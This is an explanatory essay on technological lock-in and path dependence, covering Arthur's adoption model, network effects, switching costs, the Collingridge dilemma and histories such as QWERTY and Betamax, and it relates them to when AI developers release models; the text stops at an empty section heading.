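# Release timing and lock-in: does early adoption of a technology fix its outcome, and what does delaying a release buy?

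## What does it mean for early adoption to lock in an outcome?

On more than half of the world's railway routes, the rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart. This gauge comes from a few coal mines near Newcastle, in the north of England, where horses pulled carts along primitive tramways. George Stephenson, an engineer who had worked on those tramways, used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early railways in Europe and North America. A rival team for the same contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Douglas Puffert, who has written a history of the choice, reports that engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's, and that many would choose one today if they could start again, but that they do not think conversion would repay its cost. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in service, but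 new track has to fit the railway's existing wagons and the lines it connects to, so each replacement has kept the old gauge.

Economists call this kind of persistence lock-in, and they have argued since the 1980s about how common and how harmful it is. If the early form of a new technology tends to determine what comes later, its developers may have reason to delay releasing it, as some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) did in 2026.

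### The terms

A release makes a technology available to people outside the organisation that developed it. A drug company releases a medicine on the day pharmacists can first dispense it, however long its chemists have had it in the laboratory. People adopt a technology when they start using it and keep using it. Someone who buys a bread machine, uses it twice and puts it away has not adopted it in this sense. Developers choose when to release a technology, but they can only influence whether people adopt it.

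An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present costs and preferences. A worn track across a park is an example. The first few walkers happen to cut the corner in one place, later walkers follow the flattened grass, and nobody could work out the route afterwards from the terrain alone. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) puts a case in a different category if the same events would lead to the same outcome in any order. Page also distinguishes the claim that the past affects what happens next from the claim that it affects where things end up. Whether farmers, trappers or gold-seekers went west first may have decided which parts of the United States filled up first, but settlers might well have crossed the continent in any case. Similarly, an early lead can decide which technology sells most this year without affecting which sells most in twenty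 years.

Lock-in is a state that persists because switching is too expensive or difficult for each user, or requires many users to switch together, even if another state would be better. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where people start driving at about the same time, with no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers use both sides until one side gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and everyone else follows. After that, a modest reward won't persuade any one driver to switch. The winning side may be worse than the other or just as good. A technology's survival is therefore not evidence that it is bad, and economists still dispute how often markets settle on a worse one, most famously over the QWERTY keyboard.

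The island's drivers converge because of increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each new user makes the technology more attractive to the next. Returns can increase even when users don't need to match one another. A plumber who has fitted fifty heat pumps does the next one faster and with fewer mistakes, so a late customer gets a better deal than the first one did. Arthur, whose mathematical model shows how chance can determine which technology wins under these conditions, notes that some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers run out of good places to put dams.

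A network effect is a form of increasing returns in which a product is worth more to each user when more people use it. The telephone is the usual example, because it is useless if nobody else has one. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) describes an indirect version. People who own the same type of computer benefit when more people buy one, even if they never communicate with each other, because programmers then write more software for it.

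A switching cost is what a user loses in money, effort, data or skill by changing to another technology. Moving a bank account takes effort, and a traveller who changes airline loses progress towards free flights with the old one. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace switching costs to a buyer's wish that purchases made at different times should fit together, and network effects to the wish to fit in with other people. A person with a switching cost can accept the loss and leave, but a person held by a network effect gains little by leaving alone, which is why an office tends to change its word processor all at once or not at all. Farrell and Klemperer also remark that lock-in is seldom absolute. It is probably best to think of it as a loss, sometimes a very large one, that somebody would have to accept in order to switch.

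Both forces give early adopters more influence than later ones, which Klemperer calls "excess early power". The first buyers choose according to their own needs and what people know at the time, and later buyers inherit the result. Firms therefore sell cheaply to the first customers and recover the money afterwards. A firm with a better product to come can overcome this advantage by also setting low prices now to win over early buyers, but Klemperer thinks late developers more commonly struggle.

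### What exactly is locked in

People can mean quite different things when they call a technology locked in. They may mean that one product has won. Users of personal computers want the operating system with the most programs, and programmers write for the system with the most users. This loop was central to the American and European competition cases against Microsoft.

They may instead mean that a technical design has become standard, whoever sells it. No company owns Stephenson's gauge, and any firm can sell equipment for either of Japan's two electrical frequencies. In the 1890s the main utility in Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second and the one in Osaka bought American generators that ran at 60, and eastern and western Japan still use different frequencies. According to *Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression*, the split hindered the formation of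 a single national grid and can leave the power system fragile in a disaster such as the earthquake of March 2011.

Lock-in can also mean that society can no longer restrict or withdraw a technology without more disruption or expense than it would accept. This sense matters most for safety, and it can apply even when no product has won the market. By Arthur's account, a buyer in 1904 who wanted a steam car could choose among dozens of types, including the Stanley, the White and the Toledo. None of those is on sale now. Drivers who dislike one make can buy another next time and lose little by switching, so competition between makes has stayed open for more than a century. Withdrawing cars altogether would be much harder, because suburbs, supermarkets and working days depend on people having them. Governments have still managed to restrict cars in part, eventually forcing manufacturers to clean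 up exhaust fumes, so control is a matter of degree. A product can also dominate its market and remain easy to withdraw, as when a medicine has only one seller but a regulator can still take it off the shelves.

Market shares are therefore evidence about products and little else. Customers switching freely between AI chatbots would not show that a government could still take chatbots away.

### Release by degrees

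A technology reaches the world in steps, some easier to reverse than others. A company develops the technology and then often uses it internally. An AI company, for example, may use a model to write the company's software for months before any outsider has access. Neither step is a release, but staff may come to rely on the model, and rivals may hear of it and speed up their own work. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few chosen users before the public, so for a while it knows who all the users are and can contact them.

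General release makes the technology available to everybody. If it runs on the developer's own computers, as the best-known chatbots do, the developer can still change it or switch it off for all users at once. Releasing an open-weight model removes that control, because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer cannot delete other people's copies.

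Whether a developer can recall a technology is a separate question from whether its adoption has locked in an outcome. An open-weight model that nobody runs has locked in nothing, even though it can't be recalled. A company can easily shut down a chatbot on its own servers, but it may find doing so close to impossible once millions of people and businesses have arranged their work around it. Adoption can also begin before the release date. Klemperer notes that firms commonly announce products in advance, and where network effects are strong, buyers' expectations matter so much that the product that looks likely to succeed does so for that reason. A developer that postpones a release while advertising it may therefore postpone less than it seems to.

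### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why people seldom fix a harmful technology before it spreads. Early on they could change it, but they do not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee the dirty air or the lead in petrol. Now the damage is well known, but change is hard because so many other things depend on cars as they are.

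Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma was to keep technologies flexible, so that people can correct mistakes when they come to light. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, because he thought people dealing with a new technology cannot even list everything that might happen. In his sense, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage it does in the meantime is small and quick to remove. According to Genus and Stirling, this means planners should keep several technical options alive, choose low fixed costs when they are unsure, and prefer many small units to a few enormous ones. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power, the American space shuttle and prefabricated tower blocks.

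He also described how ordinary prudence can entrench a system. Electricity planners, anxious not to run short, forecast generous growth in demand and built power stations to meet it. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which made the forecast look right and further building look sensible. Such a forecast is hard to prove wrong because acting on it helps make it true.

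If a developer can release a technology in steps, Collingridge's advice clearly favours a small release before a large one, with enough time between them to find mistakes. His principles conflict on open weights, a question that arose decades after he wrote. Open weights cannot be corrected quickly, because faulty copies stay in circulation. But they also spare users from depending on one supplier, and Collingridge wanted that sort of variety.

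The dilemma does not always hold, because people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects early and sometimes control them late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, supports both points with the record since the 1970s. A new technology can have familiar risks. For example, a novel factory still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists can predict the effects of its smoke without understanding its product. Regulators eventually made manufacturers produce cleaner cars, though millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Civil aviation and nuclear power are more surprising examples, because nobody could calculate their risks reliably in advance. Both had a fairly small number of competent operators, several layers of safeguards and hardly any political opposition to strict rules. The article describes their safety record as a success, far from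 the cataclysm that many people expected of nuclear power.

This is good evidence that the dilemma doesn't always hold. It is weaker evidence that waiting is always safe, and the article itself counts catching up as success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. It also identifies some kinds of cases where the dilemma still holds. One is harm by a mechanism that nobody knew about, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that the chlorofluorocarbons already in wide use could destroy the ozone layer. Another is harm that depends on how people behave once they have the technology, as with smartphones and driving. The article places AI in a further group, technologies so diffuse and loosely defined that regulators struggle to target them with rules.

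Croy objects to the remedy because flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and deciding how much to spend on it takes at least a rough forecast of how bad the mistakes could be. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. Croy argues that if ignorance were complete, one might as well choose a design at random. But it rarely is complete. An engineer in 1990 could say far more about the likely consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the car itself. This argument seems right, and it also applies to delay, which is another way of giving something up for flexibility. Delay is worthwhile only if people have some idea what they are looking for and can act on it when they find it.

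If early adoption locks in a product, a design or a society's loss of control, then release timing matters, because faults present at release become harder to correct afterwards. Delay may then allow time to find and correct those faults while that is still easy.

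## How can an early lead become permanent?

In 1890 the English economist Alfred Marshall considered what would happen if several firms competed and each did better the larger it grew. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, he thought the market would go to whichever firm first got a good start, but he could not work out which one that would be. In the 1980s Arthur found a way to study the problem by modeling customers who arrive one at a time in random order. His idea met enough resistance that the 1983 working paper went through 14 rewrites before a journal published it in 1989, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it.

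### Why one adopter attracts the next

Adoption can make a technology more attractive in at least five ways. People learn from using it, as the heat-pump plumber did. They also benefit from connecting with one another, as telephone users do, if their versions of the technology work together. Producing more of it can also make it cheaper. In Arthur's example, a railway that carries more freight spends less on each ton, so it can lower its rates and win customers from the roads. In a country where the roads got ahead first, the same process could favor the roads.

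Other firms may supply products and services that go with the leading technology. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, give the example of foreign cars, which sold slowly at first because buyers knew that few garages had experience repairing them. People may also choose a technology because they expect others to choose it.

The benefits of learning and scale depend on past adoption. An airline that buys a well-tested aircraft benefits from all the earlier flights of that type, whoever buys the next one. The benefits of connecting to other users and of complementary products also depend on future adoption. Someone who buys a telephone, for example, cares who will have one next year. Arthur's model deals with past adoption, and Katz and Shapiro's with what buyers expect.

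### A race between two technologies

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and cannot put off the choice. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. Each person takes whichever technology is worth more to them that day and keeps it. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

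Each technology has a basic value to each kind of person, and every earlier adopter adds a fixed amount *g* to it. Take somebody who leans towards B, and write *a* and *b* for the basic values of A and B to that person. If *m* people have already adopted A and *n* have adopted B, the person will choose A when

*a* + *gm* > *b* + *gn*, or in other words when *m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*)/*g*.

People give up their own preference when the other technology's lead in adopters reaches the preference gap divided by the gain per adopter, regardless of the total number of adopters.

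Suppose each person values their preferred technology £1.95 more than the other, and each adopter of a technology adds 10p to its value. When A is 19 adopters ahead, its extra users are worth £1.90, so a person who prefers B still chooses B. When A is 20 ahead, they are worth £2, and that person chooses A. People who prefer A choose it too, so from then on everybody chooses A and its lead keeps growing. If B gets 20 ahead, the same thing happens in its favour.

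Until one side leads by 20, each arrival moves A's lead up or down by one with equal probability, so the lead follows a fair random walk. Let *p*(*d*) be the chance that A wins when its lead is *d*. The next arrival changes the lead to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, so *p*(*d*) is the average of *p*(*d* + 1) and *p*(*d* − 1). Only a straight line has this property, and it must run from 0 at a lead of −20 to 1 at a lead of 20, so *p*(*d*) = (*d* + 20)/40. The expected number of further adopters before lock-in is 400 − *d*², because it must be zero at either limit and, between them, one more than the average for the two neighbouring leads.

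| A's lead when the race starts | Chance that A wins | Expected further adopters until lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 375 |
| 10 | 75% | 300 |
| 15 | 87.5% | 175 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 |

Even from a level start, then, chance alone settles the market after 400 adopters on average. If adoption added nothing to a technology's value, the same coin tosses would matter less as the market grew. After 10,000 adopters the lead would typically be around 100, or 1% of the total. If adoption made a technology less attractive, as with Arthur's dam sites, new adopters would keep choosing whichever one was behind, and both would survive.

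### A head start as an earlier release

In this model, a head start is much like an earlier release. Suppose A goes on sale while B is still in development, and ten people have to replace their equipment before B is ready. All ten take A, including those who would have preferred B, and A wins three times in four. If A's developer holds it back until both are ready, each wins half the time. If the developer waits so long that B gets ten adopters ahead, A's chance drops to one in four.

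None of these delays prevents lock-in. If one developer delays, the other technology becomes more likely to win, which is only an improvement if that technology is at least as good. If both developers wait equally long, the odds stay the same and lock-in comes later, so the winning version can include any fixes its developer made while waiting. Time in the model is measured in adopters. A race from a level start lasts 40 days on average if ten people arrive each day, and less than half a day if a thousand do. Fast adoption therefore leaves less time to find and correct faults after release before the market settles.

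These figures depend heavily on the coin being fair. If 55% of people lean towards B and 45% towards A, and nothing else changes, A's chance of winning from a level start is about 2%. A head start of ten raises it to about 13%, so A is still likely to lose. A head start also matters less when people have stronger preferences. If the coin were fair but the gap were £19.95, the lead needed would be 200, and ten early adopters would raise A's chance only from 50% to 52.5%. So an early release has most influence when the technologies are closely matched, preferences are weak, and each adopter adds a lot to a technology's value.

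Once the market has locked in, reversing the outcome gets steadily more expensive. When A is 100 ahead, a person who leans towards B would need more than £8.05 to choose it, and a person who leans towards A would need more than £11.95. Arthur therefore thinks that a government with a clear favourite should intervene at the beginning. In the example, paying 50p to everyone who chooses A, starting with the first arrival, would reduce the lead A needs to 15 and raise the lead B needs to 25. A's chance from a level start would then be 62.5%. If the government waited until B was 30 ahead, the same 50p would achieve nothing, because even people who lean towards A would be £1.05 better off with B before the subsidy. Arthur also warns that if a government wants to keep both technologies going, a small subsidy won't revive the loser, and one large enough to work may drive out the winner.

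A market can lock in to a worse technology without any bad luck. Suppose everybody has the same tastes, A is worth £10 at the start and gains 10p per adopter, and B is worth £9 and gains 30p. The first person takes A, which makes A slightly better for the second person, so everyone after that takes A too. After 100 adopters A is worth £20, and B would have been worth £39 if those people had chosen it. Nobody made a mistake, since each person took the technology that was worth more at the time, and B would have overtaken A only after several people had adopted it. In Arthur's model, adopters cannot pay one another to try B.

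### What people expect others to choose

In Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model, customers first predict how many users each firm will have, and the firms then decide how much to sell. The model allows only outcomes in which those predictions are correct. It does not require customers to buy one after another.

Suppose two firms make identical products at no cost. There are 100 possible customers, and each values the product alone at somewhere between nothing and £100. Belonging to a network of 100 users is worth a further £100 to each customer. If everybody expects the first firm to get all the customers, it can charge £100 and all of them will buy. The second firm's product works just as well, but people expect it to have no other users, so the firm would have to give it away. If everybody had expected the second firm to win, it would have won instead. The firms could also share the market equally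 if people expected them to.

Katz and Shapiro do not model where buyers' expectations come from, which is an important gap for decisions about release dates. An early release may well persuade people that a product will win, and Katz and Shapiro mention that buyers may treat a large market share as a sign of quality. But buyers could expect a well-known firm to win before it has released anything, and then a small rival's head start might make little difference. In their model, a firm with no competitors may also earn less than it would with one, because customers foresee that it will charge high prices, expect fewer people to join, and offer less for the product.

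### Why users who would all gain may stay put

Replacing an established technology raises a similar problem. Suppose two hospitals exchange patient records on an old system, which is worth 10 to each. A new system would be worth 13 to each if both used it. If only one hospital moved, it would get 6, and the one still on the old system would get 7.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this kind of choice in 1985. If each hospital knows the other's figures, and they can move one after the other, both will switch. The second will follow because 13 is more than 7, and the first can foresee this, so it is safe to move. Suppose instead that each hospital thinks there is an even chance that the other dislikes the new system too much to follow. Moving first is then worth 9.5 on average, halfway between 13 and 6, while staying put is worth at least 10. So both stay on the old system,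 although each would follow if the other moved and both would be better off with the new one. A hospital will move first only if it thinks the chance of being followed is better than four in seven.

Both hospitals will switch if either wants the new system enough to use it alone, because the other will then follow. They may also switch if they talk first, though Farrell and Saloner found that talking need not help when users' preferences may conflict. The argument for moving first is weaker with thousands of users, because the first user has to trust a long chain of others to work out that they should follow. A very large user, such as a national health service, is in a better position because every hospital that deals with it would have a strong reason to switch too.

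People can also switch too readily. Farrell and Saloner showed in 1986 that newcomers may choose a new technology because it suits them, without considering the loss to existing users, who are left with fewer people to connect to. So the technology that replaces a collapsed network is not necessarily better.

When a developer finds a fault after release, how easily users can switch to the corrected version depends largely on whether it works with the old one. If it does, each user can switch when convenient. If it doesn't, users who switch can no longer work with those who haven't, which is the problem the hospitals faced.

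### When the lead does not last

Arthur's result fails if the gains from adoption run out early enough. In the example, suppose that only the first 15 adopters of each technology add 10p. A lead is then worth at most £1.50, so nobody will give up a preference worth £1.95 for it, and both technologies survive. If the gains stop after 100 adopters instead, lock-in is possible, but a technology can't be driven out once it has 81 users. With 81 users, B gains £8.10, which together with the £1.95 preference for it exceeds the £10 that A can ever gain from its users. From a level start, both technologies would usually reach 81 users. Arthur gives a real case in which strong preferences kept two technologies in use. Cotton mills used both ring and mule spinning machines until the 1920s, because the ring was more efficient but could only handle a narrow range of cotton, and manufacturers had access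 to different grades.

A new rival can also be good enough to make up for the missing users. In the original example, this gets harder with every user the leader gains, because the benefit of extra users has no limit. If the benefit stops growing after 100 adopters, a newcomer with no users has to be just over £10 better to win over somebody with no preference, however many more users the leader gains. Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, had a rule of thumb that an incompatible improvement must be ten times better to succeed. That is only a businessman's guess, but it gives a rough idea of how large the advantage may have to be.

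An owner who is willing to lose money at the start can also change which technology wins. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, call such an owner a sponsor. Suppose equal numbers of people buy this year and next year, and next year's buyers will pay £5 extra to be on the same network as this year's. Technology A costs £10 to make in both years and technology B costs £12. If nobody owns either, any firm can make them and competition keeps prices at cost, so this year's buyers choose A and next year's follow. If somebody owns B and this year's buyers choose it, the owner can charge next year's buyers up to £15, the price of A plus the £5, and make £3 on each. The owner can therefore afford to sell B for £9 this year, which undercuts A, so B wins even though it costs more to make.

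If both technologies have owners, the one that will be better later has the advantage. Suppose A still costs £10 in both years, while B costs £14 this year and £7 next year. Winning this year's buyers would bring A's owner a profit of £2 on each of next year's buyers, and would bring B's owner £8. A's owner can therefore cut its price to £8 this year and B's owner can cut its price to £6, so B wins even though it costs more, both this year and over the two years together. Katz and Shapiro found that the technology that is better today has the advantage only when neither has an owner. On this account, a developer with enough money and a better product on the way has little to fear from a rival's earlier release.

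Other work is less reassuring. In *New Network Goods* the advantage comes from something outside the product, such as a successful launch campaign, and may not last. If one firm has the advantage in the first period and its rival has an equally large one in the second, the first firm wins. *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) describes a laboratory test of the 1986 model, with two sellers and two groups of buyers who chose in turn. The buyers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the overall results gave it only mixed support. The strategy also needs an owner who can survive the early losses and raise prices afterwards, which a new company short of money may not manage. Farrell and Klemperer add that late developers also tend to struggle because established firms have little need to offer a better deal where buyers' expectations follow past market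 shares.

The last way to escape lock-in is to make the technologies work together. If A and B are fully compatible, each new adopter adds 10p to both, so a lead gives no advantage and people who lean towards B can always choose it. With partial compatibility, where users of the other technology count for half as much as one's own, the lead needed for lock-in doubles from 20 to 40, and the expected number of adopters before lock-in, starting level, rises from 400 to 1,600. People can also get a similar effect by owning both products, as many households did when they bought a DVD player and kept their video recorder.

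The leading firm has the least reason to agree to compatibility. In their 1985 model, Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit customers and firms taken together, while small firms tend to favour it. Even if firms can pay one another to cooperate, they may not reach an agreement, because part of the benefit goes to their customers. The leader can block a common standard, which needs every firm's consent, but one willing firm can make an adapter on its own. In the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's, and by the mid-1980s video game makers were selling adapters for their rivals' cartridges and fighting over the adapters in court.

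## How often has an early lead locked in a worse technology?

Arthur proved that a market can settle on the worse of two technologies. How often real markets do so is a historical question, and economists have disputed almost every proposed case. They have also meant different things by "worse".

Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who doubt that harmful lock-in is common, divide path dependence into three degrees in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). Suppose a shopkeeper puts the paint at the back of the shop and the bolts by the door, and the layout stays because customers learn where to look. If the opposite layout would have worked equally well, the persistence does no harm and the path dependence is first-degree. It is second-degree if paint later becomes the best seller, which nobody could have foreseen, and moving the shelves would now cost more than it would save.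 Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake, in which somebody knew, or could have found out, that another layout was better and worth the cost of changing, but the shopkeeper kept the old one.

Only avoidable mistakes count as market failures in this scheme. A clumsy arrangement may still be the best one available, given how hard it is to get everyone to agree on a change. A mistake that could have been avoided in the past also counts, even if it is now too late to fix. The scheme suits the question Liebowitz and Margolis cared about, whether governments should overrule markets. Someone choosing a release date also has to worry about mistakes that people couldn't have avoided with what they knew at the time, because a developer who waits may learn something new.

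### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the QWERTY layout, still used on most English-language keyboards, the leading example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter by trial and error because the metal arms that struck the paper kept jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but sales were poor, and the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Competitors were already building typewriters without these arms. One rival keyboard had ten letters in the row where the typist's fingers rest, enough to write more than 70% of English words.

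Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which instructors taught from the late 1880s on Remington's layout. Offices bought machines to suit the typists they could hire, and typists learned the layout that offices had. Few employers wanted to pay for training that a typist could take to another firm. Manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits.

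David called QWERTY "the wrong system" on the evidence of a keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. He said US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Liebowitz and Margolis could not get the Navy report from the Library of Congress, the National Archives or the Navy's own library, and eventually got a copy from a group promoting the Dvorak keyboard. They suspected that the scholars who cited the report had never read it. Their article *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the Navy's experiment for general readers.

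The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard for two hours a day. They started at 32 words a minute and reached 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, gained 28% with extra training on QWERTY. The report does not explain how the typists were chosen. The Dvorak group scored well above average for dexterity but started far below the Navy's typing standard, so they probably had plenty of room to improve on any keyboard. They also had newly overhauled machines, and the report does not say whether the QWERTY group did.

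The experimenters also measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which raised that group's starting speed and lowered its final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the change to the starting speed alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

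In 1956 Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran a better-controlled test for the US General Services Administration. Ten government typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. That is more than 100 hours, compared with the 52 that Dvorak reported for the Navy typists, according to Bigler's *The Dvorak Keyboard* (2003). Strong then gave the ten more Dvorak training, while ten QWERTY typists of similar skill trained further on QWERTY. The QWERTY typists improved faster, and Strong concluded that switching would never pay for itself.

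Strong's test involved only 20 people, all of whom already knew QWERTY, so it is better evidence about whether to switch than about what a beginner should learn. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong. But other small studies found similar retraining times. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists were still slightly below their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group extra training on QWERTY.

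Puffert reports that ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY at between 2% and 6%, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. If retraining takes 100 hours, during which the typist does no useful work, and the gain is 5%, the typist needs 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. With a gain of 2.6%, it takes more than 3,800 hours. A professional typist might still find this worthwhile, but somebody who types for an hour a day would need more than five years even at 5%. If, as Strong found, spending the same 100 hours on QWERTY would bring a similar improvement, there is no reason to switch.

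QWERTY may also have been a good design to begin with. Sholes's machine jammed when the arms of two neighbouring letters rose one after the other. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words, on that machine would use neighbouring arms in succession only 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025) cite this count in *Hidden in Plain Sight* as evidence that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for its machine. They also read some 600 letters and other papers from Sholes's circle and found that the inventors cared a great deal about typing speed, contrary to the popular story that they wanted to slow typists down.

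On this evidence, QWERTY was a sensible choice that outlived the reason for it. By the time manufacturers began selling machines of a different design in the 1890s, typists had already learned the old layout. The loss is probably small, and most people would lose more than they gained by switching now, so QWERTY is at worst an honest mistake. David may still be right about how it won. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that rival keyboards won typing contests and that manufacturers competed hard, but Puffert points out that they never answered David's argument about typing schools. Manufacturers could have trained typists on their own keyboards, but neither side established how many did so while QWERTY was becoming the standard.

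### Video recorders

Sony's Betamax lost the home video market to VHS, a rival format from the Japanese company JVC, despite its early lead. Betamax went on sale in April 1975, and the American company RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977. Arthur used the contest as an example in 1990, but wrote that the two formats came out at about the same time. In the usual story, Betamax had the better picture and lost through bad luck and poor marketing.

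Liebowitz and Margolis think playing time decided the contest between Betamax and VHS. Sony wanted a cassette the size of a paperback, and its first tapes lasted an hour, too short for a film. JVC chose a larger cassette that lasted two hours. Sony then ran its tape more slowly to get two hours, and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, used the same technique to get four, enough to record an American football game, as RCA wanted its customers to be able to do. RCA's machine cost $1,000 and the competing Betamax model cost $996, so price hardly mattered. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. By 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market, and a year later Sony was the only manufacturer that had not adopted VHS.

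The claim that Betamax had the better picture is weak too. *Consumer Reports* tested the formats four times and preferred VHS twice and Betamax once, with one tie. Tape gives a better picture when it runs faster, and VHS cassettes held more tape, so VHS could offer a better picture for any given playing time. Broadcasters did choose Beta, but because it was easier to edit, and they rarely exchanged tapes with home users.

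Increasing returns still played a part. Puffert cites a 1992 history by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and dealers backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Video shops later stocked more films on VHS, and Sony gave up, but VHS was well ahead before the shops appeared, so they cannot explain how it overtook Betamax. Buyers would not have lost much by staying with Betamax, since its tapes ran for five hours by the early 1980s. The persistence of VHS was therefore harmless, and Betamax's two-year lead did not last.

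### Reactors, railways and electric cars

In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan put forward a more troubling case, the light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water and used in most nuclear power stations. By Cowan's account, as Puffert summarises it, engineers adapted the design from the reactors in nuclear submarines, and the United States rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War because demonstrating peaceful nuclear power quickly mattered more politically than finding the best design. Engineers then gained so much experience with light water that it remained the rational choice for each new plant. Cowan thought there were good scientific reasons to believe other designs might have been better with the same amount of development.

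In this case delay could have helped, because engineers could have spent the time testing the alternatives. But nobody can be sure what they would have found, since nobody developed the other designs to the same extent. The same uncertainty applies to electric cars. Some economists have suggested that Americans might have done better to choose them over petrol cars around 1900, because a century of work on batteries would have made electric cars much better. Liebowitz and Margolis object that nobody can prove or disprove this, because it depends on what people would have learned from research they never did.

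They are right that the claim is hard to test, but it may still be true. Electric cars now compete seriously with petrol ones, so batteries clearly had room to improve. It is much less clear that engineers in 1910 could have improved them enough, because modern batteries depend on chemistry and electronics that came decades later.

Cowan also modeled this problem mathematically in 1991. Each time somebody tries a technology, it improves and people learn more about how good it is. Private users have no reason to weigh what their trials teach others, so they may settle on one technology before they have properly tried the rest. A planner who valued that information might avoid this mistake by experimenting more. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that such a mistake would be avoidable in principle. Whether a mistake was honest or avoidable can therefore depend on whether anyone had the means to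 find out more first.

Puffert argues that the narrowness of Stephenson's gauge has cost less than the use of different gauges in different places. In the late 1830s locomotive builders found his gauge cramped, and engineers in several new regions chose a wider one, but better locomotive design soon removed most of its advantage. From the 1860s others chose narrower gauges, which allowed tighter curves in mountains. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. Each choice looked reasonable to people who were building a local line and did not expect long-distance traffic to matter much. They could hardly have learned otherwise by waiting, because that traffic grew only after they had built the railways.

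North American railways removed most of their differences in track gauge fairly quickly once it was profitable to do so. Spain has kept its own gauge because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert concludes that the losses came from a lack of foresight, not market failure, so the choices were honest mistakes in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms. The mistakes also lasted, and every region that has settled on a single gauge has settled on one of the earliest gauges.

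### British coal wagons

The best candidate for an avoidable mistake is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. The American economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these wagons in 1915. Puffert relies on work by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment.

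The railways did not replace the small wagons because collieries and many other firms owned them. Nineteenth-century regulations required the railways to carry even outdated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

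Van Vleck had defended the small wagons in 1997, arguing that they let customers take coal in small deliveries and saved on road haulage. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) accepted this argument in an encyclopedia entry. Scott later showed that few customers benefited from small deliveries, and that Van Vleck's estimate of the savings was low mainly because it assumed the same owners and regulations would remain. Even so, Puffert is not certain that the mistake was avoidable, because nobody has estimated what it would have cost to change the law earlier.

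Farmers can face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Some would like to control pests partly with insects that eat them, but pesticide drifting from a neighbour's field kills those insects. According to Puffert, a 1996 study by Cowan and Gunby found that the method works only if all the farms in an area adopt it, and that persuading everyone is often too difficult. Reliance on pesticides is not always permanent, because new pests or resistance to the chemicals sometimes force farmers to change.

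### How common is each kind?
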